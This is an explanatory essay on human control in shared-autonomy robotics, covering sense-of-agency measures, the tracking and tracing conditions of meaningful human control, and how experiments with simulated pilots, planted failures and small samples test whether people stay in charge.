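### Feeling in control

A person's *sense of agency* is the feeling that their own actions change what happens around them. A leading explanation, the comparator model, is that people compare what they expected an action to do with what they observe. They feel in control when the two match and less in control when they notice a mismatch.

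Researchers usually measure the sense of control with questionnaires, which record a considered judgement. In a subtler method, people estimate the delay between pressing a button and seeing a result. They tend to underestimate the delay when they caused the result, an effect called intentional binding. These estimates pick up a feeling of control that people may not be able to describe.

In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025) had 24 people steer a robot arm toward a can with a joystick. The arm blended their direction with a straight line to the can. The assistance weight was 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and participants weren't told which. As the weight rose, the arm took shorter paths and people reported less sense of agency, for example by agreeing less that they had been controlling its movement. Path length and sense of agency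 had a correlation of 0.52. Some people scored above neutral on agency while the arm took a nearly ideal path, so an efficient path and a sense of agency don't always conflict.

Collier and colleagues propose estimating agency during a task by measuring the angle between the user's command and the arm's movement. If someone pushes forward while the robot's assistance steers right, an assistance weight of 0.25 turns the movement 18 degrees away from the push, and a weight of 0.5 turns it 45 degrees. Larger angles went with lower ratings.

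But a small angle doesn't mean that the person had much influence. At a weight of 1, the joystick in this study controlled only the arm's speed, not its direction. Someone who happened to push straight toward the can would still see the arm go exactly where they pushed, and could easily believe they were steering.

People with full control can feel less in control than people with assistance if they can't make the machine do what they want. In Liang and colleagues' study of emotion-triggered assistance, the group working without help rated their overall control at 5.8 out of 10, while the groups with geometric and emotional triggers rated theirs at 6.5 and 7.4, even though the robot sometimes took over one of the arms. All three groups gave similar ratings for how well the arms responded to their steering. The assisted groups also felt more mastery of the task, so their ratings of overall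 control may reflect how well the task went. These differences, like those in workload, could be due to chance.

IDA's pilots, too, rated their influence about as high with the copilot as when flying alone. Collier and colleagues cite other experiments in which automation strengthened the sense of agency, including one where people took credit for the improvement that assistance had produced, even though they knew they were being helped. A high rating can therefore mean that the copilot did what the person wanted, or that the person didn't notice how much it was doing.

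### When people prefer to do more of the work

Collier and colleagues also gave their participants a dial for setting the assistance weight at any time. In 53.6% of 192 attempts at picking up a bottle or a golf ball, the average setting was at or near 0.5. In 20.3% it was around 1, and in 4.7% it was 0. But the dial started at 0.5, and in two thirds of attempts participants didn't move it after the task began. Some may have wanted half the control, and others may have been too busy with the joystick to adjust the dial.

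Studies of people who might rely on such robots give better evidence about preferences. Collier and colleagues describe a study in which people with spinal cord injuries used a robot arm for three weeks, either steering it themselves or letting it work on its own. The autonomous arm took significantly less effort, but average satisfaction at the end was higher with manual control. In a study of robot-assisted feeding for people with mobility impairments, participants also tended to prefer the modes that took more effort and gave them more control.

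Lack of experience with the alternative doesn't fully explain such choices. In a third study, users could adjust how the system divided control between them and the robot. They chose settings that performed worse than the best available one, even after trying it.

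## What performance tests show about whether the human is in charge

People who choose a weaker setting because it leaves them more to do care about something that a success rate can't measure. "Being in charge" is too vague to test as it stands, but it splits into four questions that researchers can study separately:

- Does the outcome follow the human's goal?
- Can the human stop or redirect the machine in time?
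- Does the human know who is controlling what?
- If something goes wrong, does responsibility lead back to a person who understood the system?

Control of a single journey can be divided. A taxi passenger chooses the destination but can't reach the brake. A driving instructor with a second brake pedal can stop the car while the pupil decides how to steer. The pilots in IDA's study usually landed where they meant to, although nobody had told them which kind of assistance was on.

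### Meaningful human control

The best-known account of what it takes for a human to be in control came out of the debate about autonomous weapons. Many governments and campaigners agreed that weapons should remain under "meaningful human control", but nobody had a detailed theory of what that meant. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposed two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing. Having a person in the loop is not enough to meet either condition, since someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on helps to cause every action without deciding anything.

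*Tracking* means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The test, which comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, is whether the system would have acted differently if the reasons had been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A copilot could pass an easy test in the same way, because if the landing pad is nearly always on the left, a copilot that always drifts left will appear to follow the human's commands.

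*Tracing* requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that the commanders will decide when it is safe to use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Although everyone has acted in good faith, nobody meets both requirements, so the system fails the tracing condition.

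Neither condition guarantees that the pilot is in charge. For example, a car that prevents its driver from speeding may be tracking the legislature's reasons rather than the driver's. The conditions also don't guarantee good behaviour. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it.

The definition leaves open whose reasons count, and *Human-controllable AI* (2025) also points out that tracking is not value neutral. Even with only one person, a system can track some reasons and not others. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception* (2024), a case study of Tesla users, divides a person's reasons into moral (such as obeying regulations), strategic (going home), tactical (overtaking) and operational (steering). A car could overtake exactly as its driver likes and still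 take the wrong road home. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes this as tracking proximal reasons perfectly while failing to track distal ones.

The same paper discusses a deeper objection, that a system should track the reasons a person ought to act on, not just the ones that move them. If a tired pilot wants to rush a landing, a copilot that slows the descent may be following the better reason, but it also takes a decision away from the pilot. More landing data wouldn't settle whether following the better reason matters more than leaving the decision to the pilot.

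*Meaningful human control* (2021), by Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, turned the account into four properties to make it usable by engineers. Designers should define the situations in which the system may morally operate. The human and the machine should have compatible pictures of each other and of their surroundings. The human should have enough ability and authority to control the outcome. Every action should be linked to a person who knows they are responsible for it. The last three properties correspond roughly to knowing who is controlling what, being able to stop the machine, and being able to trace responsibility.

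### Nine landing sites

A copilot that flies perfectly but ignores its pilot would score 100% if the landing site were the same in every episode, because it would learn where the site is. The same copilot would score only 1/9, or about 11%, if the experimenter drew the site at random from nine and didn't reveal it to the copilot, because it could only guess.

If one of the nine sites is the goal 80% of the time, a copilot that always flies there will succeed 80% of the time. A success rate is therefore evidence of the pilot's influence only to the extent that it exceeds what the copilot could get by always choosing the most common goal.

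In *Shared Autonomy with IDA*, only the pilots knew which of the nine landing sites was the target. Their 91.7% success rate is therefore good evidence that they determined where the craft landed, at least in this game.

Reddy and colleagues' results show why it is worth measuring the baseline as well as calculating it. Their copilot without a pilot landed at the right place in 2.6% of episodes, but another copilot, trained with the sensor pilot, did so in 18% when paired with a pilot who never pressed anything. The sensor pilot pressed nothing only when the pad was directly below, so this copilot probably descended roughly where it was and sometimes landed on the pad by chance. With the sensor pilot's signals, it succeeded in 46% of episodes. The pilot's information therefore accounts for only 28 of those 46 percentage points.

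In many robot tasks, the goal does not vary. In the assembly tests in *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy*, a gear always had to go on its shaft. The diffusion copilot built from expert runs scored between 0.94 and 0.96 on gear meshing with all five simulated pilots, although the pilots' own scores ranged from 0.84 to 0.99. That consistency is useful if everyone wants the gear on the shaft, but it provides no evidence about what would happen if a pilot wanted to put the gear somewhere else.

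To test whether the outcome follows the human's goal, an experimenter should assign the goal at random, keep everything else the same, and see whether the outcome changes with the goal. In a landing task, the experimenter should also report safe landings at the wrong site separately from crashes. Such a landing means that the machine did something competent that the pilot didn't want, while a crash may only mean that the pilot and machine flew badly together.

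### Real and simulated humans

Many of these experiments, including all of Tan's comparisons, use programs in place of people. Teegavarapu and colleagues, who developed Q-OIL, compared simulated supervisors with real ones. Eight people who knew how to operate a robot remotely each supervised a simulated arm on three tasks while it learned. This produced 24 training runs and about 200,000 recorded steps.

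The real supervisors tended to take over after the robot had stopped getting closer to finishing the task or had started moving away from it. The gap in quality between the robot's current action and the best available one was about the same when they took over as when they didn't. Simulated supervisors, by contrast, often take over when that gap is large.

The researchers built a simulated supervisor that takes over with probability

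$$g_t=\begin{cases}p_{\text{high}} & \text{if } V(s_t)-V(s_{t-k})<\delta,\\ p_{\text{low}} & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $V$ estimates how close the robot is to success, $k$ is the number of steps to look back, and $\delta$ is the least progress that counts as satisfactory. Suppose $k$ is 10 and $\delta$ is 0.02. If the value has risen only from 0.40 to 0.41 in ten steps, the supervisor will probably step in, even if the latest action was fine. If it has climbed from 0.20 to 0.39 and one bad action then lowers it to 0.38, the supervisor will probably wait.

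People's corrections were often imperfect too. The human's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the participant. Sometimes the person was trying a different approach, such as grasping an object from the left when the robot was learning to grasp it from the right.

The choice of simulated supervisor affected which learning method looked best. HG-DAgger did relatively well when the supervisor reacted to single bad actions, and HIL-SERL did better when the supervisor took over at random. Methods that copy the human were competitive when the simulated corrections were flawless, but not when real people made the corrections. A method may therefore do best in simulation because the simulated supervisor is unrealistic.

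Tests with the simulated progress-based supervisor ranked six learning methods by final success in the same order as tests with four real people, a rank correlation of 1. Two random orderings of six methods would match less than once in 700 tries, so the agreement was probably not luck. But it is limited evidence that the simulation is faithful. Swapping two neighbouring methods would lower the correlation only to 0.94, and two of the six methods failed to learn in the time allowed with real people, so their relative order may not mean much. Two simulations can also produce the same ranking while giving very different estimates of how well each method works.

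The model was much worse at predicting individual takeovers. On data not used to tune it, 17.5% of the takeovers it predicted matched real ones, compared with 8.4% for random guesses made as often as the human took over. It missed 39% of the real takeovers. This accuracy may be good enough for choosing a training method, but not for estimating whether a supervisor would prevent a particular accident.

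The finding about stalled progress may also partly reflect the experiment's instructions, which told participants to step in when the robot was failing or making too little progress. The goals and starting positions were fixed, and the tasks involved moving and placing objects, with no danger to anyone. If supervisors elsewhere also watch mainly for a lack of progress, an agent moving quickly toward the wrong goal could get far before anyone stops it. In that case, testing the agent with a simulated supervisor that checks every action would make it look easier to stop than it is.

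#### One copilot with five simulated pilots

Simulated pilots cause similar problems. *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation* tested its copilot on nut threading with five of them:

| Simulated pilot | Score alone | Score with copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Replays a person's recorded commands (used in training) | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Neural imitation of a person | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Expert | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Expert with added noise | 0.24 | 0.69 |
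| Expert with delayed reactions | 0.49 | 0.65 |

The copilot helped all five, but how much it appears to help a human operator depends on which of the top two rows a researcher uses. Both rows represent people, and each came from less than five minutes of recordings, yet the copilot takes one most of the way through the task and the other barely a fifth of the way. In Reddy's experiments, a copilot trained with the laggy pilot helped the noisy pilot land in 23 of 100 episodes but never got the sensor pilot to the pad, because it had learned to assist someone who was trying to fly and the sensor pilot only pointed.

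Testing with several different simulated pilots can find such failures with little effort, but it can't show how people will change their behaviour once they notice the assistance.

### Small samples and rare failures

Eight people flew 90 episodes each with IDA, and none of those 720 episodes ended with a safe landing at the wrong site. That doesn't mean the true rate is zero. If wrong-site landings have probability $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing none in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

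$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

For 720 clean trials, the upper bound on the error rate is 3/720, or about 0.4%. At that rate, a delivery drone that made 100 landings a day would land in the wrong place every two or three days. To lower the bound to one in 10,000, the researchers would need 30,000 clean trials of up to 30 seconds each, or up to 250 hours of flying.

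The 720 trials were also not independent, because each person flew 90 of them and some pilots may have habits that repeatedly confuse the copilot. A standard correction for grouped data divides the number of trials by $1+(m-1)r$, where $m$ is the number of trials per person and $r$ is the correlation between trials by the same person. Even if $r$ is only 0.05, the divisor is $1+89\times0.05=5.45$, so the 720 trials carry about as much information as 132 independent ones, and the bound rises to 2.3%.

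Finding unusual users requires testing more people, not running more episodes with the same eight. If 30% of all pilots had a habit that led to wrong landings, a random sample of eight would include none of them about 6% of the time.

The bound also applies only to the conditions of the test. A clean record with nine known sites sets no upper limit on failures at a tenth site, with a pilot who changes their mind halfway, or with a broken sensor. Creating such situations deliberately is usually more efficient than waiting for them to occur.

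### Goals the copilot was not trained on

McMahan's team trained IDA's value estimates on only five fixed Reacher targets, then let targets appear anywhere. The noisy pilot still hit more targets with IDA's help than alone, 2.4 a minute instead of 1.6. All the pilots in this test were programs, and a new target for the robot's fingertip is a fairly mild change.

In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a more demanding test with people, using a robot arm that has no fixed list of goals. A language model proposes likely goals, such as opening the oven, from a description of the scene and revises the list as the work goes on. The robot then applies Bayes' rule to the person's joystick movements to find the most likely goal.

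The design leaves most of the control with the person. The robot helps only when the probability it assigns to one goal exceeds 0.8, and then with an assistance weight of 0.1. If the person and the robot command the same speed in opposite directions, the arm moves the person's way at $0.9-0.1=0.8$ of that speed. If the person's movement points away from the movement each listed goal would require, the robot stops helping.

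Twelve people used the arm on some tasks for which it had ready-made skills and some for which it had none. When the arm had no skill for a task, they had to steer it through the whole first attempt. The language model then wrote a skill based on the recording, and by the third attempt every participant succeeded. Under SAPS, the blending system from Zhou's study, about 67% of attempts at these tasks succeeded, even though users told it their goal aloud.

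Participants said that SAPS "often resisted their inputs". They also complained that CASPER, which carries out a whole skill once it has selected a goal, "kept interrupting by predicting the wrong goal". Eleven of the twelve preferred the new system. Participants succeeded about as often and as quickly with it as they did unaided, but spent less time steering.

Only the new system got three attempts at the unfamiliar tasks, so participants had also practised by the time it reached 100%. The experimenters also chose all the tasks, and the language model was good at predicting sensible goals. Fu and colleagues mention putting a sponge in the microwave as a possible but unlikely goal. Asking people to do things like that would better test whether the robot follows the person or its prediction of what people usually want.

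### Commands the copilot disagrees with

When the pilot and copilot want the same thing, the result is the same whoever is in charge. Their disagreements are more informative, and researchers need to report those in which the pilot was right separately from those in which the copilot was right. Suppose they disagree 100 times, and the pilot is right in 20 cases and the copilot in the other 80. A copilot that always overrides the pilot makes the right choice 80% of the time, but it also overrides the pilot all 20 times the pilot is right.

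*SAFe-Copilot* provides partial evidence on whether the human is in charge. It built 40 driving scenarios for studying the choice between a human plan and an automated one, and tested its system with a deliberately imperfect simulated driver. Survey respondents agreed with the system's choice in 92% of cases, but they were judging as outside observers. A driver whose plan the car has just rejected might feel differently, and agreement with a choice doesn't show that the driver could have reversed it.

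A fuller test would have people make a safe but unusual manoeuvre, such as passing an obstacle on the side the copilot doesn't favour. It would then measure the time from the person's first opposing command until the machine moves their way. Users' complaints about SAPS suggest that this delay matters to them, but don't show how long it lasted.

### Planted failures

A falling takeover rate is ambiguous, so researchers who want to know whether people would stop a failing machine have to make it fail and time the response. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) did this in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, and also asked drivers how much control they felt they had.

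Twenty-four people drove along a simulated country road at a fixed 50 kilometres per hour, overtaking slower traffic. They had a steering wheel but no working pedals. After one manual drive, each made eight drives with automated steering, four with haptic shared control and four with traded control. During every automated drive, the car steered toward a motorcycle without warning and would have hit it if the driver hadn't intervened.

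Drivers reacted faster with haptic shared control than with traded control, and their minimum time to collision was longer. This supports the case Abbink made against de Winter, although Abbink co-wrote the study. The reaction times are not quite comparable, because timing stopped when the driver's force on the wheel began to oppose the automation's under haptic control, but when the driver had gained authority over the steering under traded control. The minimum time to collision doesn't have this problem, but the evidence for a difference in it was weaker.

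George and colleagues expected people who felt more in control to react faster, but in the questionnaires, higher ratings for "sufficient control" went with slower reactions. Complacency doesn't fit the comparison between the two systems, because haptic control had both the higher ratings and the faster reactions. The researchers suggest that a driver who reacts late has to make a bigger correction, which may feel more like being in control. A high rating is therefore poor evidence that someone can stop the machine in time.

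Drivers also rated how well the car had understood their intentions, and they gave higher ratings when they and the automation pushed against each other less. But the car was following a pre-recorded path and never adapted to any driver. A questionnaire about mutual understanding can therefore measure how smooth the steering feels, and a designer could raise the score by making the motor push less firmly.

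Every automated drive lasted less than two minutes and contained a failure, and the researchers had told participants that the system might cause collisions. Because participants expected trouble, the results are probably a best case, and the experiment didn't test how people would respond after six uneventful months. The drivers were aged 23 to 36 and came from one university's student and research community. George and colleagues present the results mainly as a trial of their method.

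Planted failures could also test whether people know who is controlling what. Ratings of influence like those in IDA's study can't be checked against a correct answer. Researchers could instead replay a landing, stop it at several moments, ask whether the pilot or the copilot had fired the engine, and compare the answers with the log. A pilot who does no better than chance can't tell who was in control, even if they rated their own influence highly.

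### Sessions without assistance

Switching the copilot off shows what the human can still do alone. *Proximal State Nudging* measured people's unaided driving before and after assisted practice, though only over about an hour. Most other studies include unassisted trials for comparison but don't use them to look for changes in the pilot's unaided performance. In IDA's study, each person flew three solo blocks. Comparing them would show whether unaided flying improved or got worse, but the main results pool them into a single success rate.

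If pilots know that the copilot has been turned off, their performance shows whether they still have the skill to fly without it. Turning it off without telling them tests how well they understood what it was doing, measured by how long they take to notice. This second test should be done in a simulator, because a pilot who relies on the copilot to level off before touchdown may not notice that it is off until the aircraft crashes.

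### Who answers for the result

None of these experiments tests tracing, because each studies only the person at the controls. George and colleagues asked drivers whether they felt responsible and found no evidence that this depended on how often they had taken over. Some drivers felt less responsible when the wheel pushed them into a manoeuvre, and some when their hands were off it. Someone who doesn't feel responsible may be slower to act. But tracing also covers the company that tuned the steering and the regulator that approved it.

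To test the tracing condition directly, researchers could separately ask the designer, the person who approved the system and the operator, before a planted failure, what the machine will do and which of them would have to answer for it. If the designer predicts the crash but thinks the operator is responsible for preventing it, and the operator accepts that responsibility but expects the machine to cope, the system fails the condition even before it is switched on.
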